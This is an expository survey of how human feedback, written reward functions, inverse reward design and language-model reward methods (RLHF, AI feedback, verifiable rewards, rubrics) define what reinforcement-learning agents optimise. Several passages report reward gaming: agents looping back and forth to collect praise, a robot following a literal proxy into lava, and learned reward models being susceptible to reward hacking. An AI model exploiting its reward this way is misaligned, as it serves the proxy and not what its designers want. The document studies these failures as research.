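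Methods like these show the weakness of the broad view. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, with the help of 1,935 examples that included people's written explanations of moves. They gave the advice the most weight at the start and reduced it in steps. For the last 4,500 of 10,500 games, the agent's policy came from the game's reward alone. The advised agent learned to play decently much sooner than an agent without advice, which struggled for the first 3,000 games and then gradually caught up.

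Tasrin and colleagues state that the aim was still to maximise the environment's reward. Calling this "human feedback" is accurate, but readers could wrongly take the phrase to mean that people set the goal.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

The main objection to putting button presses into the reward is that people don't press buttons the way an environment pays out rewards. Say a trainer gives the coffee robot 1 for each step towards the desk and −0.5 for each step away, and that the robot tries to maximise its discounted total with $\gamma = 0.99$. Going straight to the desk in 20 steps earns

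$$\sum_{t=0}^{19} 0.99^t \approx 18.2$$

Stepping forward and back forever earns

$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 25.4$$

So the robot gets a higher total by pacing up and down than by delivering the coffee. Each of the trainer's judgements was sensible, and the problem came only from adding them up.

This happens in practice. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found in *Policy Shaping* that agents could get stuck in infinite loops when feedback converted into reward was infrequent or inconsistent. In Frogger, they therefore had to make each label worth no more than 1 point, while crossing the road earned 500. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

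Knox and Stone compared discount factors for human feedback in 2012, and Najar and Chetouani report that a factor of zero worked best. With $\gamma = 0$, the coffee robot only compares 1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back, so it walks to the desk. But feedback used this way indicates which action is best now, which is closer to a value than to a reward.

Ho and colleagues explain such signals by arguing that people who teach with rewards and punishments use them to communicate. A trainer who presses "good" means something like "yes, that way" and doesn't expect the robot to try to collect as many presses as possible, so the trainer has no reason to make the penalties for stepping back cancel the praise for stepping forward.

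Other habits are equally awkward for an agent that treats a press as a reward. Thomaz and Breazeal found that when people have only a feedback button, they also use it to suggest what the agent should do next. Performance improved significantly when teachers had a separate way to offer guidance. People also give less feedback over time. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped pressing by the end of the fifth game of Tetris because they thought the agent couldn't get any better. An agent that treated presses as reward would stop receiving it just as it became competent.

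Trainers may also raise their standards as the agent improves. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009 but had not tested it. MacGlashan and colleagues, who developed COACH, later showed that feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

A press can still count as human feedback, because the objection is only to one way of using it. Two of the best-known methods in the field avoid the problem by using it differently.

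### COACH and policy shaping

COACH applies each press directly to the policy. If $w$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $f$ for the feedback and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha f\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction in which to change $w$ to make the action more likely. Standard policy-gradient methods use nearly the same formula, but where they use the return, COACH uses $f$, the trainer's opinion of how the action compares with the agent's usual behaviour.

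A robot with two actions might use a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. One "good" with $f = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ then raises an action's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 95.5%. A trainer who stops praising a habit the robot has already learned therefore does little harm.

Griffith and colleagues also treat feedback as information about the policy, but they combine it with an environment reward. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each "good" or "bad" label is right with probability $C$. If an action really is the right one, the probability of seeing $g$ good labels and $b$ bad ones is proportional to $C^g(1-C)^b$. If it is wrong, the two exponents change places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right:

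$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = g - b$$

Only the difference between the number of "good" and "bad" labels matters. With feedback that is right 80% of the time and two more "good" labels than "bad", the result is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or 94%. A difference of one would give 80%, and a difference of three would give over 98%. With feedback that is right 55% of the time, a difference of two gives 60%. At 50%, the labels carry no information, however many there are.

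The agent then multiplies this policy by the one it has learned from the environment's reward:

$$\pi \propto \pi_R \times \pi_F$$

Suppose there are two actions, and the probabilities based on experience are 30% for the first and 70% for the second. If the probabilities based on feedback are 94% and 6%, the combined probabilities are about 87% and 13%. More experience can shift them back. Designers don't have to tune how many points a "good" is worth, as they do in the older methods.

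The experiments used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, on five-by-five and four-by-four grids. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program then gave all the feedback during the experiments, with a chosen frequency and error rate. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, with adding feedback to the reward, and with control sharing, which lets the feedback choose the action some of the time. The Pac-Man results below cover 300 games, averaged over 500 runs. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than one without feedback.

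| Method | Every action labelled, always right | Half labelled, 80% right | Every action labelled, 55% right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Feedback added to reward | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

Advise did best with perfect labels and did almost no damage with nearly random ones. In the middle case, action biasing did better in Pac-Man, but Advise scored higher in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09. The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it was given the true error rate, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods on perfect feedback and kept those settings. When they tried other settings for action biasing with 55% accuracy, the best one ignored the feedback.

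If the feedback came from people, someone would have to estimate its error rate. When the labels were right 80% of the time but Advise was set to assume 55%, it gained almost nothing from them. Setting it to assume 100% sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can leave the agent with a worse policy if feedback is rare. They also left out delayed presses, which TAMER had to handle from the start.

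Researchers disagree about how to classify a method like this. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi argue that labelling an action "bad" generally removes it from the available options, so they class binary criticism as guiding exploration rather than shaping the policy. But Advise only makes the action less likely, and their own table lists what appears to be the Advise study under "policy".

COACH and Advise both bypass the reward, but people set the goal only in COACH. The COACH update contains no environment reward, so people's button presses determine what the agent ends up doing. Advise assumes that people's labels point towards the behaviour that the environment already rewards most.

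### A 2026 attempt to sort the methods

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by what they do to the task reward. Additive shaping adds a term to it. Reward replacement trains the agent on something else. A third class redistributes or relabels the existing reward, and "reward-adjacent" guidance leaves the reward unchanged and acts on something else, such as the policy. The distinction matters to Bahrpeyma because the standard theorem on when shaping preserves the best policy applies directly only to added terms.

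Bahrpeyma's review discusses four methods that learn from interactive human feedback. Bahrpeyma classes TAMER and its later version, Deep TAMER, as reward replacement, and COACH and policy shaping as reward-adjacent guidance. The review classes none of the four as additive shaping.

This is a useful correction to the view that all such feedback is a bonus on top of a reward, but the classes don't fit perfectly. Knox and Stone wrote that the trainer's signal is "not an exact replacement for a reward function", since a TAMER agent doesn't add it up over time. COACH has no task reward to leave unchanged, and putting it in the same class as policy shaping hides the fact that people set the goal in COACH but help with an existing goal in policy shaping.

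The absence of additive methods also seems to be an accident of which papers were selected. One version of TAMER+RL is missing from the review's table, even though it trains the agent on $R + \beta\hat{H}$, which is additive shaping by Bahrpeyma's definition. Bahrpeyma says the sample is not systematic and its gaps may reflect which papers were included. In the research Griffith and colleagues reviewed, the most common way to use feedback was to add it to the reward.

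## The evidence view: a written reward is itself a human statement

Najar and Chetouani leave hand-written reward functions out of their account of human advice, and Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF by contrast with them. But a person who writes a reward function is also trying to tell a machine what they want, and people often do this badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as an observation about the designer's goal, not as its definition. Like a demonstration, a comparison or a press of the off switch, the function is evidence about a goal that nobody has fully stated.

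On this view, the same formula is a specification if the learning algorithm maximises it as written, and feedback if the algorithm uses it to estimate what the designer meant. Surveys classify this idea differently. Kaufmann and colleagues accept proxy rewards as feedback when people supply them interactively, while *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) covers inverse reward design as a kind of reward engineering.

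### What the designer probably meant

In the main example from *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive into the lava if it maximises the reward she wrote.

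The method separates two reward functions. The true reward is what Alice wants, including her views on lava, and the proxy reward is the one she wrote. Both are weighted sums of measured features $\phi$, with weights $w^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde{w}$ for the proxy. The robot is given $\tilde{w}$ and the training environment $\tilde{M}$, which is the map Alice had in mind when she wrote the formula, and has to estimate $w^*$.

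For that it needs an assumption about how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice tends to pick a formula that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is over the routes $\xi$ that the robot would take on the training map if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures Alice's skill as a designer. With $\beta = 0$ she would pick a formula at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she would nearly always pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given what she wrote:

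$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\, P(w^*)$$

Suppose that crossing a square of lava is worth either 0 or −10 to Alice, with equal prior odds. The training map had no lava, and her reward formula gives lava a weight of 0. After training, a shortcut over one lava square would save 2 points. A robot that reads the formula literally takes it. A robot that infers the true reward learns nothing about lava from the zero, because any other weight would have produced the same routes in training. The odds stay even, so the expected value of crossing the lava is −5, the shortcut is worth −3 overall, and the robot goes around.

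If the training map had contained the same shortcut, the zero would have been informative. Suppose Alice could have written either 0 or −10, and $\beta = 1$. If lava is harmless, writing 0 gains her 2 points, so she writes it with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. If lava costs 10, writing 0 loses her 8 points, so she writes it with probability of about 0.03%. After seeing the zero, the robot would put the chance that lava is harmful at roughly 1 in 2,600 and take the shortcut.

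The calculation is hard for realistic problems, because the likelihood has to be normalised over every formula Alice might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of alternative formulas. Another turns Alice's formula into a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training under her formula, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

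### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the two simpler conditions, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain. In one, it had an indicator for lava that was never active in training. In the other, it had two sensors whose readings matched on every square in training but differed on lava, which the first sensor registered as grass and the second as the target. This second condition imitates a racing game in which earning points coincides with winning until the player finds a loophole.

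The two harder conditions had no indicator for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, a linear model predicted these scores from the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier sorted each square into one of the three known terrains, and the reward depended on the classifier's output.

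The robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than those that took the written reward literally. With raw numbers, the results were similar to those in the simpler conditions. With the classifier, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

These robots were more cautious than the one in the worked example. Maximising expected reward means planning with a single average reward function, which discards the uncertainty the method was built to find. Instead, the robots drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst case. If the chance of harmful lava were only 10%, the shortcut would be worth +1 on average, but a robot planning for the worst case would still go round the lava as long as its sample included a reward function that penalised it. For the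 same reason, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Worst-case planning also depends on which reference point counts as zero reward. The researchers compared several in a preliminary test and kept the one that worked best, the average of the features in training. They made this choice by hand, and it substantially affected the results. They also simulated the reward designer, using formulas that they set or drew at random. The results therefore show that the inference works for a designer who overlooked lava, but provide little evidence about the other mistakes that real designers make.

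### One formula for many kinds of statement

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to most of the ways in which people communicate with robots. They model each one as a choice from a set of options $C$:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

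Here $c^*$ is what the person did, $r$ is the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better option. The grounding function $\psi$ translates each option, such as a sentence or the press of a switch, into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores only behaviour. When the options are two clips and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used.

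| What the person does | What else they could have done | Robot behaviour that represents the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one of two clips | Pick the other clip | The chosen clip |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | The demonstrated route |
| Pushes the robot's arm as it moves | Push it any other way | The planned movement, smoothly bent through the new position |
| Presses the off switch | Do nothing | The movement so far, then standing still |
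| Presses "bad" | Press "good" | The movement the person had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Write any other reward function | The routes it produces in the training environment |

Suppose the coffee robot is about to brush past a vase when somebody turns it off. Standing still is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 1 if the person doesn't mind about the vase and −3 if they do. With $\beta = 1$, a person who doesn't mind presses the switch 27% of the time, and a person who minds presses it 95% of the time. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the press raises the probability that the person minds to 78%. The robot can use this to avoid vases in future, whereas an ordinary off switch only stops it once.

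The treatment of "bad" matches MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people giving praise judge behaviour against what they expected. Language is also better interpreted as a choice among the things a person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues had to adjust several of the original methods to fit the formula, and they don't expect it to cover every kind of feedback.

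This view lets robots combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. A person's choice of how to respond is also informative. Somebody who turns a robot off could have corrected it instead, so they probably thought a small correction would not be enough.

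### Writing a reward for one environment at a time

If a formula is only evidence, a designer no longer has to find one that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment and then combined them:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i)$$

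Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the true reward and $\tilde{\theta}_i$ for the weights the person chose in environment $i$. The separate rewards can disagree. An engineer designing for an empty corridor might give the coffee robot any weight for keeping its distance from people. Because that weight had no effect in the corridor, it has little effect on the estimate of the true reward. The weight chosen for a crowded lobby affects the estimate much more.

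The researchers recruited 30 people online to set rewards for navigating a grid and another 60 to set them for a simulated robot arm moving around a person, a table and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot followed a route shown on the screen. Everyone tried both designing a separate reward for each environment and designing one reward for all of them.

Across the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also worked better in new environments, with 69.8% less regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour). Because the separate method used Bayesian inference, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards for a fairer comparison. In the grid study, this improved the single rewards, but the separate ones still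 did better.

Further experiments in other grid environments found smaller gains, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. It disappeared with two types, because the problem was easy with either method, and with all five, because people had to consider every type at once with either method. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

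Participants always saw the route they were supposed to produce. The studies therefore tested whether people could express a given goal, but real designers often have to work out the goal as they go.

### Asking the designer

Inverse reward design learns only from the reward that the designer thought worked best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises price, sees the program choose a $6 flight with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stops. The program then correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and her formula contains no information about how much she dislikes them.

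The proposed solution is to have her choose from small sets of reward functions. For example, she might choose between two formulas that ignore stops, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't buy either if the nonstop flight were available, but choosing the second formula shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her. The program calculates which question is likely to be most informative and presents that one.

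In tests with simulated designers, as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than plain inverse reward design. Carefully chosen questions did better still and often recovered the true reward completely. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for asking about inferior options. If all we know about a person is that they are gradually learning to act well, their behaviour in general reveals only their favourite action in each situation, not how they rank the rest.

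Mindermann and colleagues call this reward design, but choosing between two formulas by looking at the behavior each would produce is close to comparing two clips. It is therefore hard to say whether Alice is writing a specification or giving feedback, and the algorithm does not depend on the distinction.

### The model of the person

Somebody still has to write the model that interprets these choices, including $\beta$, the options people are assumed to have had, the link between options and behaviour, and the prior over possible rewards. In the off-switch example, changing $\beta$ from 1 to 3 raises the probability that the person minds about the vase from 78% to about 95%, although the person did the same thing.

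Mistakes about which rewards the designer could have written can be worse. In the earlier example where the training map contained lava, the robot became almost certain that lava was harmless because Alice could have written −10 and didn't. If her software had no slider for lava, she could only have written 0, so the odds should have stayed even.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues then simulated demonstrators on grids containing lava and gave the robot wrong assumptions about which routes the demonstrators could have shown.

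The wrong assumption often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they tested. When the best route was one that the robot wrongly assumed the person could take, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list included everything the person could do, and 2.06 if the person also had options that weren't on the list. The largest loss in the second case was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose the best of some bad options, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they wanted to go through lava for as long as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

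Jeon and colleagues accept that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They also note that in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, designers may want to fix some constraints in advance. In those cases a formula should be read literally, because the designer doesn't want later feedback to change how it is interpreted.

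### Separating goals from rationality

Inferring a person's goals requires a model of how they act on those goals, even when their behaviour is known perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

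Three explanations fit anybody's behaviour perfectly:

- The person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

Silly as these sound, ruling them out requires an assumption about people. Jeon and colleagues' formula contains $\beta$ and $r$ only as a product, so a person with $\beta = 1$ and reward $r$ makes every choice with the same probability as one with $\beta = -1$ and reward $-r$. No number of comparisons, demonstrations or written formulas can tell the two people apart. Researchers therefore require $\beta$ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people generally try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because observations alone cannot supply them.

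When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

They also argue that any sensible account of human biases would be more complicated than the silly explanations. This part, which they present as a conjecture, is less convincing. The silly explanations must include a complete description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest such description may be the one that mentions real goals and biases. But the problem of the minus signs remains even if the conjecture is false.

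### How good the assumptions have to be

But people interpret each other successfully all the time, so the necessary assumptions may be modest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate the planner and then inferring the reward. Their simulated demonstrators included short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random errors.

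| What the algorithm assumed or knew | Share of the maximum reward obtained |
| --- | --- |
| The demonstrator is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The demonstrator is rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| The demonstrator is close to rational, and the network learns the biases | 86% |
| The true reward on some tasks, from which the network learns the biases | 90% |
| Neither closeness to rationality nor any true rewards | 3% |

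So a weak assumption accounted for almost all the difference, and learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model. However, using a neural network as the planner reduced performance. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, the learned models reached about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact model. Shah and colleagues also assumed that demonstrators plan in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption about people.

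A wrong model might also do little harm if it is nearly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results in both directions. With continuous actions, one can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still produces a large error in the inferred reward. But this requires the person to deviate at exactly the actions that appear in the data. If choices respond smoothly to changes in the reward, in a sense they make precise, then

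$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \leq \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of the person}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the person's choices depend on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. In experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

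*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a more pessimistic result. For a wide class of models, any mistake, however small, about how much a person discounts the future removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. This is compatible with the result from Hong and colleagues because it concerns models under which several rewards explain the same behaviour, while they assume that only one does. A wrong $\beta$ is much less serious than a wrong discount factor.

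People's mistakes can even make it easier to infer their rewards, if the model of their behaviour includes those mistakes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the two rewards nearby are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

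A robot also doesn't always need to know the true reward. Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences from people's decisions, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the data. The cautious robot in the lava experiments uses the same kind of reasoning. It never finds out what Alice thinks of lava, but it can find a route that is acceptable under all the likely answers.

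Interpreting comparisons of clips requires a model of people as much as interpreting written formulas does. The main difference is that the options in a comparison are on the screen, whereas for a written reward someone has to guess what else the designer might have written. Developers who use standard RLHF also take the fitted reward model literally. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons give information only about the kinds of outcome that people compared. If no clip contained lava, the reward model's score for lava is as arbitrary as the zero in Alice's formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "proxy reward" for any approximation of what the designer wants, including one inferred from people's choices.

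## The language-model view: sort methods by what computes the reward

People who train language models sort training methods by what computes the reward, the number the model receives for an answer. They seldom treat that reward as evidence about somebody's goal. Most current methods fall under four labels: human preferences (RLHF), AI feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics.

Suppose a user asks a language model how to descale a coffee machine. In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's earlier comparisons scores the answer. With AI feedback, a second language model makes the comparisons instead, often following written principles. A verifiable reward comes from a program, which can check whether the answer stays under 100 words but not whether it is clear. With a rubric, a language model usually checks the answer against a list of criteria, such as "tells the user to rinse the tank afterwards".

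| Label | Who writes the standard | Who applies it | What number results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human preferences (RLHF) | Nobody in full; labellers use their own judgement and the developer's instructions | People, and then a reward model that predicts their choices | Any number, of which only the differences between answers matter |
| AI feedback | Developers, often as a short list of principles | A language model, often followed by a reward model | Usually the same as in RLHF |
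| Verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Whoever wrote the answer key or the test | A program | Usually one of two values, such as 0 and 10 |
| Rubrics | Experts, developers or a language model | Usually a language model | Usually a score between 0 and 1 |

These labels describe different aspects of a method. "Human" and "AI" refer to who judges, "verifiable" to how the check works, and "rubric" to the form of the standard. If a doctor writes a list of criteria and a language model applies it, the method uses both a rubric and AI feedback, and its standard came from a person.

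### Where the labels came from

The names for these methods date from 2022 to 2025, and the systems that popularized them are no longer current. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) did the most to establish AI feedback. Its developers wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used the list to judge which of two answers was less harmful, so they collected no human labels about harm. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so the method only partly replaced RLHF.

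One stated advantage was that developers could change the objective without collecting new labels, as they always could with hand-specified objectives. But when the objective is a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", the model that applies it determines most of what the principle means.

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected to this amount of discretion. They split a safety policy into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

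$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers on purpose, so that the policy already determined how the answers should rank. They then fitted the weights to that ranking. The new human judgements were the researchers' own labels on 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's prompts.

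The model trained with rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained with human feedback on safety and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers' policy defined which requests the model should refuse and their method directly rewarded following that policy's clauses. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model they tried as a grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

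Mu and colleagues call their method AI feedback, and a language model does supply the features $\phi_i$. Otherwise, the reward looks like one a robot designer might write as a weighted sum of distance, tilt and speed, with sensors supplying the values.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The method keeps the objective of RLHF, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but replaces the reward model with a checking function:

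$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developers used about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school maths, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the checks seemed to introduce noise.

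The paper acknowledges that verifiable rewards are common in reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee, for example, is also verifiable. RLVR is therefore mostly a return to hand-specified objectives, for tasks where the specification is short and a program can check whether it is met.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained with a reward that added the scores from two rules with equal weight. The accuracy rule compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. During training with this reward, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

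The developers said they avoided learned reward models in reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

The final R1 model is harder to label. For general questions, the developers used learned reward models, which they describe as capturing human preferences. But the helpfulness reward model was trained on AI feedback, because the preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough result. The developers also rewarded the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier for people to read. Even "hand-specified", the clearest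 of the four labels, can therefore mislead, because the developers chose this formula to suit human preferences.

In 2026, developers commonly combine these signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all large language models developed in China. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 uses rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement in words. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. Companies only partly document these practices, so outsiders can't tell how much each signal contributes.

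### How a rubric becomes a number

The usual formula is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. For the coffee machine, a rubric might have these criteria:

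- tells the user to rinse the tank with clean water afterwards (weight 5)
- gives the ratio of descaler to water (weight 3)
- mentions how often to repeat the treatment (weight 2)

An answer that meets the first two criteria but not the third scores (5 + 3)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. Shan and Shao give the same sum without the division, so this answer would score 8 under their formula. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

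The formula reduces to RLVR when there is a single criterion of weight 1 and a program compares the answer with a known one. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as a special case of rubrics. This is mathematically correct, but the formula doesn't specify what decides whether $c_j$ is 1. A program that compares two numbers gives the same verdict every time, but when a language model judges whether an explanation is adequate, part of the goal comes from the model's own standard of adequacy.

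A weighted average also lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. An answer that omits the rinsing but meets the other two criteria scores 0.5, and so does an answer that mentions only the rinsing. These answers aren't equally good, because following the first could lead someone to drink descaler. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mark some criteria as essential and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any of them.

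The same method uses a program to check each criterion whenever possible. For the ratio of descaler to water, a language model would extract the figure from the answer without seeing the correct figure, and a program would compare the two. A language model judges only the criteria that can't be checked this way. If every criterion can be, the method becomes ordinary RLVR. On tasks that combine images and text, its average score across 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than RLVR's, depending on the training data.

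Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted average, although it hides how the judge weighs the criteria. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional made little difference. The model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them, so weights that designers choose carefully may have little effect on the result.

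### Why trainers want partial marks

One attraction of rubrics has nothing to do with whose goal they express. Many of these systems, including DeepSeek-R1, use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. With a pass-or-fail reward and a probability $p$ of passing, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and a group of eight, that is 43%.

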